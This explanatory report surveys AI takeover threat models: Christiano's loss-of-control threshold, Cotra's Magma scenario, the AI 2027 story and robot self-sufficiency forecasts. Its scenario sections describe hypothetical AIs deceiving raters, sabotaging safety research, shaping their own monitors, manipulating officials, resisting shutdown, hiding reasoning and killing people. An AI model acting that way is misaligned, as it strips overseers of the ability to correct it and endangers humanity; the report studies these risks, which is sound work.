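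People in these fields rely on AI to tell them what is going on and what to do about it. AIs also do most of the monitoring of other AIs and much of the policing.

Christiano gives no percentages, only "most" and "the large majority," which he applied to code, trading and investment but not to the army or the power supply. He remarked that if the economic impact of AI doubled every year, it wouldn't take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or about ten years.

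Christiano thought that if all the AIs in such a world wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He didn't consider this the controversial part of the talk, since he expects the same to be true in futures that go well, where people wait until they have good reason to trust the AIs before relying on them. In his view, crossing the threshold means that human control then depends on what the AIs are trying to do, which is not a disaster in itself.

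### Who controls the force

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments under Christiano's *What failure looks like* that its wording would mislead people. A Vox article had described the scenarios as if they involved no robot armies, and had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman read the scenarios as ones in which every effective army would already be robotic and even a united humanity could not defeat the AIs by force.

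Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he didn't want to make the robot army the test, because he expected failure soon after it became possible and thought humanity could fail in easier ways than losing a clean war. He worried that people who pictured such a war would think unity and stability could solve the problem, when these would only buy time. Shulman accepted that AIs might act earlier, since humanity isn't united in practice, but replied that either way the AIs end up controlling the means of coercion, and that readers should know this.

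They also disagreed about part I. Christiano thought that AIs trained on human approval would probably avoid killing people for some time, because killing would look bad to the raters. He conceded that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon, perhaps after about a year. Shulman thought a world only partly under human control would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would lose nearly everything. But he could imagine AIs taking over some countries, for example the United States and China, while Japan's automated army still obeyed its government.

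The patchwork complicates setting a single worldwide threshold, since countries could cross it at different times. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, questioned whether AIs would need an army at all. She thought they might take over mostly by manipulation, with people doing most of any fighting.

### How much would be too much

Christiano's essay gives too little detail to determine what share of which functions AI would have to run. Clarke notes that the essay doesn't even state its basic assumption, that AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, which has to be taken from Christiano's other writing. One forum reader discussing part I imagined more than 90 percent but gave no reason for the figure.

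The percentage of the economy run by AI would be a poor measure of the threshold. A country that fully automated financial trading but ran its farms and water supply much as it does now could be well short of the threshold, and might get through a correlated failure with heavy losses and a deep recession. A country where AI accounted for a small part of national income but controlled the grid and the chain of military command could already be past the threshold. Keeping people trained and manual systems in working order would also raise it. Christiano mentions a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines, but adds that it might be very expensive.

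The threshold also depends on circumstances. Christiano expects the first failure that society cannot recover from to come during a war or a disaster, so a society with the same amount of automation might cope with the failure in calm times but not during a crisis.

Christiano's comments still put rough limits on the threshold. When somebody at the 2023 talk pointed out that losing the power grid would already kill a large part of humanity, he answered that his argument concerned the most sophisticated AI systems, not electronics in general. If every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned on people then, he thought "we'd probably be OK". So he put the threshold somewhere above the AI use of early 2023. His exchange with Shulman sets the upper limit, since he expects failure before AIs could defeat a united humanity in open war. The range between these limits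 covers nearly the whole automation of the economy.

How many of the AIs would have to rebel is equally uncertain. In the talk, Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or a coup, in which it is foolish to rebel alone but may be sensible if everyone else does. The easier it would be for the AIs to win together, the fewer of them it would take to start a cascade. Deeper dependence on AI would therefore lower the number of defectors needed and make their victory more complete. This holds only if the AIs would join one another, which is a separate dispute with its own evidence.

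Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected under the original post that being vulnerable to a joint failure doesn't make one likely. He said humanity may already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody worries about it. He also argued that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police the others. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a catastrophe might be the quicker or safer way for those AIs to gain more, especially if they expected people to try to take power back. Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized territory without much coordination. Ngo then said that coordination would be difficult among AIs about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy among AIs as powerful as countries.

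If Ngo is right, a few very powerful systems would be more dangerous than many weak ones doing the same total work. Neither the share of work automated nor the number of copies shows which of these a society has.

Ngo later reread the essay looking for concrete examples, found it "all very vague", and became less confident in the scenario. Christiano had not said whether AIs would have to control the military before a failure became permanent or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, nor how well they would have to cooperate to stop people dealing with them one at a time. The criticism is fair. Christiano defines the threshold by its result, as the point where recovery is impossible, which gives a government nothing to measure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is more practical. It advises whoever deploys an AI system to check whether the setting is a high-stakes one, such as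 critical national infrastructure, the military or AI research itself, and whether a failure there could spread. This gives officials a starting point, but it doesn't specify how much deployment is too much.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents, the people one pays to act on one's behalf. When an employer can't see everything an agent does, the agent can extract some extra pay, or the employer gets less than they wanted, but these losses are limited. Christiano's remarks to Filan suggest a reply, although he wasn't answering Hanson. He said that when things went wrong in a world of 100 billion AI workers, the AIs might have taken "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else", rather than embezzling a little money as employees might.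 An ordinary employer can call the police or hire a replacement. Hanson's comparison holds as long as people can still do those things without the AIs' help, and the threshold is the point at which they no longer can.

Christiano judged in February 2023 that people would probably be all right. AI systems have since become far more capable and more widely used, so his judgement can't settle the question for late 2026. Updating it would mean asking, for each function on his list, who could take over if the AI stopped working or began to resist. The army, the power supply and the monitoring of AI systems matter most, because people would need all three to recover the rest.

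## Cotra's 2022 scenario and AI 2027: copies of one model inside one company

By the time people lose control in Christiano's account, AI systems run most of the economy and would do the fighting in a war. People could also lose control much earlier, while nearly all the dangerous AIs are copies of one model on one company's computers. These AIs own no factories and command no troops, but they do the company's research faster than anyone can follow, and their supervisors have come to rely on them. Cotra described such a case in 2022, and AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, works one out month by month.

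### Magma and its scientist model

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022), Cotra describes a hypothetical technology company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex uses a computer as an employee would, looking at an image of the screen and producing keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict text and video and to imitate people working at their desks. It then gives Alex many kinds of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and rewards it according to how well people or automatic checks rate the results.

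She argued that this would more likely than not end in an AI takeover if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies build the most powerful models they can and don't stop before the models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as models grow, until AI can do frontier research unaided. The third is that companies take only obvious precautions against a takeover, such as punishing bad behaviour when they find it. She found the second plausible. She adopted the other two to see what would happen without special effort, and didn't claim that they were true.

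These assumptions limit what readers can learn about a threshold from the essay. Cotra assumes, without trying to show, that many copies of Alex could together defeat all of humanity if they wanted to. She focuses on why they would want to and why nobody would notice in time.

Magma keeps Alex off the internet during training and rewards it for being honest and safe. But its human raters make mistakes, and Alex comes to understand them well. Cotra compares this to the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by hiding this than by saying so. She expects training to favour what she calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the raters and deceiving them whenever that scores better. Alex would eventually pass every safety test Magma could devise, and Magma would see no reason to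 hold it back.

Magma then connects "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies to the internet. Cotra gives these figures as examples. In a footnote she reasons from training hardware, as Karnofsky did, but doesn't calculate a number. Her range is about a hundred to a thousand times smaller than his several hundred million. She often imagined the story taking place in the late 2020s, while his model arrives around 2036. A model that arrives earlier would generally have less hardware available.

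She expects each copy to read thousands of pages, or write hundreds of lines of code, in a few minutes. To support this, she compares chips with brains. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of early 2021, does about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so roughly ten of them match the researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, 10^15. Memory is the tighter limit. If each synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, stores about a byte, a brain holds 10^14 bytes, and it takes about 1,000 A100s to hold that much. Those chips could use every part of the network about 100 times as often per second as a brain uses its synapses. Alex therefore thinks very fast, but Magma gets no more thinking out of each chip, because it has bought a hundred times as many chips as it would need to match the brain's raw computation.

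The copies work on whatever makes Magma money, including chip design, robots and AI training software. As in Karnofsky's account, their work pays for more copies and makes each one cheaper to run. It also makes each copy smarter, and Cotra thinks this feedback loop could produce decades of innovation within months. Magma's data centre would soon contain a "virtual civilization" that sends out software, chip designs, financial transactions and orders for chemicals and DNA.

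Humans lose control during this phase, before any violence. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They still reward and punish Alex, but they can no longer judge single decisions, such as how many units a factory in Tulsa should make, so they ask instead whether profits are rising and people seem better off. Alex attempts a takeover later, once its chance of success is high enough that it expects more reward from trying than from continuing to please people. It could seize the data centre and write its own scores, take its human scorers hostage, or show them invented records. Cotra thinks that even if Alex cares about something other than scores, it would do better outside human control.

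If Alex tries to take over too early and Magma catches it, Magma's easiest response is to penalize it heavily in training, which would teach Alex to wait until it can make an attempt that nobody can reverse. Magma could instead shut Alex down for good, but a competitor might then deploy a similar system.

Cotra doesn't give a number of copies at which humans would lose control or a coup would happen. Her figure is the size of the workforce on the day Magma deploys it, and she doesn't estimate how much it would grow before a coup. She also thought the story was unrepresentative. She expected slower progress, with many specialised models that learn on the job over years, and put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at over 5 percent. In that slower world, weaker AIs would speed up research before anything like Alex arrived, but she wasn't convinced that this would make people much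 safer.

### OpenBrain, month by month

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story in *AI 2027*, with dates and figures. Their fictional company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. They prepared by running about 25 tabletop exercises and taking comments from more than 100 people. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The table follows the "race" ending, which they based on what seemed most plausible to them.

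| Date in the story | AIs | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3, at 30 times human speed | Write OpenBrain's code |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed | Do most of its research and run its cybersecurity |
| November 2027 | 400,000 copies of Agent-5, sharing one memory | Win the trust of the committee that oversees the company |
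| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Advises members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders |
| End of 2028 | Agent-5 and its Chinese rival | Direct factories that make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1, which has replaced both | Kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies running in March do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed. This makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only four times faster, because each extra programmer helps less and other parts of the work hold them up. In June the company runs 250,000 copies, but its research would still slow by half without the human staff. By September the AI workforce does a year of thinking every week, and the human staff can barely follow.

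Agent-4 gets its goals much as Alex does. Training rewards success at difficult tasks but rewards honesty only where someone can check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. OpenBrain has asked it to help design its successor, and instead of trying to escape, it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese company, is two months behind. In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government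 and OpenBrain set up a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a second ending that branches off here, in which OpenBrain slows down, switches to a safer way of building AI and probably ends up with systems that do what people intend. Both endings start from the same 300,000 copies running at the same speed, so a population of that size can't by itself be the threshold in the story. The outcome would have changed if two votes had gone the other way, though by then it may already have been dangerously late. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, that the second ending relies on luck. The team had tried to write one in which people take much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

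Between September and November, the AIs' abilities and people's trust in them grow more than the number of copies, which rises by only a third. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain still uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 has also read the company's email and messages, knows what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure none appears. The committee, which thinks it dealt with the problem in October, lets Agent-5 work on power plants, lobbying and defence research.

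### The off switch in December 2027

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup by December, but this would be risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". The story nevertheless places the point of no return in that month, before the robots exist.

The two claims are compatible because the officials who could use the switch rely on Agent-5. In August the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious turns up. By December the officials who could order a shutdown talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and get much of their information from it. The few people who warn them look like cranks because earlier predictions of disaster didn't come true. The 400,000 copies inside one company would probably lose an open fight at this point, but they never have to fight one.

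The scenario therefore depends heavily on persuasion. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. It describes ordinary lobbying and office politics, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. That requires only modest skill, but the officials in the story are also unusually easy to persuade. They want to beat China, they believe somebody has fixed the problem, and they never see an accident. After a memo leaked in October, Agent-4 came within two votes of being stopped. Another leak, or one failure that nobody could explain away, might have stopped Agent-5 in December.

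In AI 2027, the AIs become able to defeat humanity openly some time in the two years after November 2027. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computers and needs approval only for major decisions, which it almost always gets. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders agree to take people out of the loop. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs would overpower humanity if they turned on it. The main text gives no count of copies after November 2027, so it has no estimate of how many could win by force.

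Daniel Filan asked Lifland why the AIs wait more than two years to do so. Lifland answered that they lose almost nothing by waiting, because they already have people under control. In the meantime they can build factories, power plants and chip plants that would keep running if everybody died, which is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency. He rejected the argument that AIs would hurry because a few galaxies become unreachable every year, since these are a tiny fraction of what the AIs stand to gain. Filan remarked that the date must depend on something slower than AI progress, perhaps construction time, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic.

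He also admitted that it is a little odd for the AIs to be certain that people won't take back control but not yet certain that they can manage alone. He said the team hadn't thought very much about the exact timing, so mid-2030 is a rough guess. The killing is also a guess. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

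Lifland also explained why Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain, when many earlier writers expected a misaligned AI to break out. A few companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped copy would have little hardware to steal and would fall behind the AIs still inside the companies. It might also unite people against it if they noticed. An AI that stays can use the company's computers, and it gains influence over the company's decisions, and then the government's, as its advice proves useful.

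He thought escape makes more sense for an AI that can't make its successor loyal, because the next model will replace it if it stays. Escape might also suit an AI that could make a biological weapon, release it, and then offer vaccines to countries that agreed to help. For such an AI, the number of copies inside the company would matter much less.

### A million copies from 6 percent of the chips

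The copy counts are based on Dean's compute forecast. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year manufacturers would make about 1.65 times as many chips as the year before, and the chips would be about 1.35 times as efficient. The leading company's share would rise to 15 to 20 percent, giving it about 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. It would use 6 percent of these, or close to a million, to run the AIs that do its research.

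Dean then assumes that the company designs its own chip for running models. Each chip has the computing power of 100 H100s but reads its memory as fast as 200 of them, and by the end of 2027 the company has about 10,000 for its research AIs. Memory speed matters more than computing power here because, to produce the next token, a chip has to read the whole model and the stored context of each copy.

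Dean's model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and the working memory of 440 copies takes up another 11. The chip reads 720 terabytes a second, enough to read all 16 terabytes 45 times, which gives the 45 tokens a second in his many-copies configuration. For each quarter, he picks a point between that configuration and the fast one. He expects the company to shrink its models as its algorithms improve.

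| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents running research AIs | Parameters in the model | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 600,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 800,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 1 million | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

In the story, OpenBrain runs fewer copies than this because it runs them faster, and the total output is similar. In March 2027 it has 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed, with human speed set at ten words a second. Their combined output is about 80 million tokens a second, compared with 69 million in the table for the first quarter.

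Dean's summary gives a larger figure, about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which is harder to reconcile with his table. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce roughly 670 million tokens a second, about two and a half times what the fourth-quarter row allows. The row covers the whole quarter, and models may still be shrinking in December, which could account for some of the gap. Dean doesn't explain the rest. Elsewhere he suggests the company might average about 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed over the year.

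He calls the section with the 6 percent figure a best guess and not an informed forecast. He keeps the share of chips running research AIs low because the company would soon have more research labour than it could use. Experiments would be the bottleneck, so he gives them 35 percent of the chips in the last quarter. Another 22 percent produces training data, 20 percent trains models and 13 percent serves customers. If the company used all its chips to run research AIs, it could run about sixteen times as many. The copy counts in AI 2027 therefore depend on how many AI researchers a company would find useful.

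### Weak points in the story

The most important simplification is the single leading company. Lifland told Filan that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, and that changing this later would have meant reworking the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely. In a close race, he expects companies to release their best models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI can do, and several centres of power would be there to check one another. Filan pointed out that a misaligned AI at one of three equal companies might influence only a third of the government.

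Lifland wasn't sure that this would hold. Governments might favour one company. A small lead might also widen, since chips are worth more to the company with the best AI, which could buy them from the others. He thought that companies racing one another as well as China might be more reckless. If all the leading AIs were misaligned, they could probably cooperate, but he called this unclear because it depends on how similar their goals are. In the story, Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI reach a bargain and have both countries replace them with Consensus-1, which people believe will serve both nations. If the AIs didn't cooperate, the relevant AI population would be one company's share.

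Filan also pointed out that people in the story fail to make AI share their goals, yet Agent-4 manages this with Agent-5 at the first attempt. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts in perhaps a thousand times as much skilled thinking as the human researchers did, and deliberately slows progress to give itself time. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil new ones. He granted that if the problem is hard for people, it is probably hard for AIs too. If Agent-4 couldn't solve it and stayed in the company, an AI with other goals would replace it, and it would lose the chance to gain power quietly.

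AI 2027's plot also depends on people being unable to read the AIs' reasoning. In early 2027 OpenBrain gives its models a way to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and by September even Agent-3 can't understand Agent-4. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that AIs might still reason mostly in honest English when they automate AI research, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and their story importantly different and more optimistic. Being able to read the AIs' reasoning seems to matter more than the number of copies to whether a company loses control of them, because the committee's 6–4 vote depended on how convincing the evidence was.

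Critics have mostly attacked the speed of progress in AI 2027. The blogger titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, found problems in the model behind its dates. Lifland accepted some of their points but disagreed with titotal about whether such forecasts are worth making. One error was that the model had no diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model doubled the speed of progress indefinitely, as though easy discoveries never ran out. Correcting this and other parameters made full automation of coding arrive later. Another simplification made the forecast slower, because the team left out any new chips bought between the automation of coding and superintelligence.

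Speed affects both the chance and the date of losing control. OpenBrain has only weeks between finding evidence against Agent-4 and putting Agent-5 to work. In the story, AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland's own median estimate for a similar transition, from a somewhat weaker starting point, was two years, and he gave a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more. With that much time, an oversight committee could run many more tests and would have more chances to see a smaller failure before losing control.

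None of these details is likely on its own, as Lifland said. He recalled giving the particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 percent, because any specific guess about what an AI will want is probably wrong. He was much more confident that once people defer to misaligned AIs on everything, the outcome would be about the same whatever method the AIs chose.

### The dates since 2025

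Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times, first later and then earlier. When Filan recorded the interview, some months before it came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's was about 2035, with superintelligence a year later. The most likely years had moved less than the medians, and Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20 percent.

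*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with actual events. Measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay it further. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

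By April they had moved their forecasts earlier again. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that an American government alarmed about AI might well take over the companies, a possibility the plan leaves out. In *AI 2027* the White House considers nationalising OpenBrain and decides against it. If the government owned the company, different people would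 decide whether to switch off Agent-4, and they might be no harder to win over.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August. They had relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it could replace programmers. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers, which made them somewhat more confident.

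The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to new estimates by METR. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If that is right, AI is accelerating research about five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher some time in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a good deal. They define this as an AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the scenario it arrives in August 2027, a month before Agent-4. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, still gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

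The date also affects the number of copies. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company that reached Agent-4's level in 2030 instead of 2027 could run about 40 times as many copies of a model the same size. Lifland expected growth to slow in the 2030s, but a later start would still mean many more copies. Now that the forecast is back to 2027, the few hundred thousand fast copies in the story are again roughly what to expect, if the leading company has the chips Dean predicted.

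## Robots and self-sufficiency: how much physical capacity the AIs would need

In AI 2027, the AIs put off killing people until they have their own factories and power plants, because at first their data centres depend on people for electricity and chips. On this view, the relevant measure of scale is the AIs' physical capacity rather than the number of copies running, because no copy can run without power.

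### What the machines would have to do

Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026, when some commentators were arguing that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was already more or less AGI. She thought that people could agree on a definition of AGI that used phrases like "virtually all" cognitive tasks while picturing very different machines. Self-sufficient AIs, which could keep copying themselves after every human had died, are easier to picture.

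Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence describes what self-sufficiency would involve. Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the data centres. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace raw materials that ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for solar storms that could damage the grid. Cotra thinks this would take new science, and that the AIs might end up running on something more like bacteria than chips.

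She thinks it is an advantage that her definition depends on deployment as well as ability. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she writes, the AIs could probably go on growing and evolving for centuries. She estimates when AIs could become self-sufficient but doesn't calculate how many robots or power stations they would need. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few people still involved are essential.

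She chose the milestone partly for its link to human extinction, but it is also useful for thinking about weaker systems. An AI that tried to take over in 2026 would have to work towards supporting itself, perhaps by tricking or forcing humans into building what it needed, and people could watch for those steps. She warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, because AIs might seize control without it.

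### Six milestones

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her tests of adequacy, parity and supremacy to the AI research and AI production sectors. AI production means the chip factories, their suppliers, the power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

She expects research to be automated first. She thinks that AI agents working without any human researchers today would probably get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't be totally shocked if they could already make some progress. It would be hard to find out, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. Parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within one more year. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of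 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would put these dates years earlier.

She thinks that by then AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than they need now. Progress in production would mostly depend on installing AI in enough places and making enough robots and other machines for it to operate.

Cotra doesn't say what each milestone would do to people's bargaining power, but much of it follows from her definitions.

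| Milestone | If the people in the sector all left | What leverage people would have |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | Research would slow to a crawl | Staff could almost halt AI progress by walking out |
| Research parity | Research would slow, but less than if the AIs went | Staff could delay the next model, but their company would miss the AIs more |
| Research supremacy | Research would speed up | Staff would have no work to withhold, but people would still make the chips and the electricity |
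| Production adequacy | The AI industry would shrink drastically and survive | AIs could outlive humanity, at an enormous cost to themselves |
| Production parity | Output would fall, but less than if the AIs went | A general strike would hurt, but not as much as losing the AIs |
| Production supremacy | Output would rise | None that rests on human work |

Production adequacy is close to what Cotra means by self-sufficiency. AIs that had only just reached it could survive without people but would lose most of their industry if they killed everyone, so they would have a strong reason to keep people alive. That reason weakens as production moves towards parity, and by supremacy people reduce production more than they add to it. A date for self-sufficiency therefore shows when AIs could first survive human extinction, but not when they would gain by causing it.

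Cotra claims that a takeover would be "trivial" at production supremacy because running industry takes such a broad range of skills. She reasons that machines able to run all of industry without human help would also beat people at any contest an alien could judge by its physical result, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. She concludes that every country would depend entirely on an automated military. This also assumes that governments adopt whatever fights best. Rivalry between states makes that likely, but a government could keep human soldiers and accept a weaker army, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

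### Lee's fifty years

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. When he debated this with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, he began by saying that reporting on robots had taught him that physical products take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. The robots worked, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but he suspects a mix of unreliable parts, maintenance labour and thin profits.

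Lee thinks AIs would need humanoid robots to be self-sufficient. Once someone has a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He doesn't think anyone is close to such a prototype.

Robots can dance, but their hands lack the fine sense of touch needed to pick up an object without crushing it. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make the robots that factories already produce much more useful. Collier added that robots may not need a human sense of touch, since self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with radar and lasers. Later in the debate, Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines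 with bigger knobs.

Lee defended his argument about repairs more firmly. He said that a human body works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is no use to a business. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but said that reliability doesn't improve on a schedule. He gave the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, which could handle 99 percent of cases ten years ago, when nobody could work out how long the rest would take. Cotra didn't answer this directly and moved on to ask about weaker milestones. The reliability argument is probably Lee's best, though it is based on robots that human engineers designed and improved at a human pace.

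Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that by then AIs may also learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

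Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace the staff of a chip factory. Doing so would save their wages, but he wasn't sure it would make the factory much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the real shortage was of expertise, which is hard to move even from Taiwan to America. If he is right, that expertise may be equally hard to pass on to an AI.

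Finally, Lee argued that the work is too spread out. If the AIs need a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple robot with a human helper costs less than a humanoid. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will handle these scattered tasks. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, answer history questions and hold a conversation around the same time because companies trained them on a broad range of text.

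Lee also suspected that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger. He compared this to flight, where people build excellent aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra replied that AIs much cleverer than people might skip humanoid robots and instead direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee granted that sufficiently smart AIs would probably find a way, but thought it might take decades.

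Much of the gap between the ten-year and fifty-year estimates comes from disagreement over how much intelligence can speed up physical engineering. Lee and Cotra would change their minds on similar evidence. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra wants to see better robot hands, more humanoids, and a survey of which steps in making chips and power still need people.

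### How many robots there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time to double, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
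| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Extrapolating the trend for humanoids gives about 75 million robots in 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection. The starting numbers are tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because few humanoids can do much useful work.

Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 4 December, reports the newest count, by the market analysts Counterpoint Research. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots between July and September, about as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the year to the end of September. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) had projected more than 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total.

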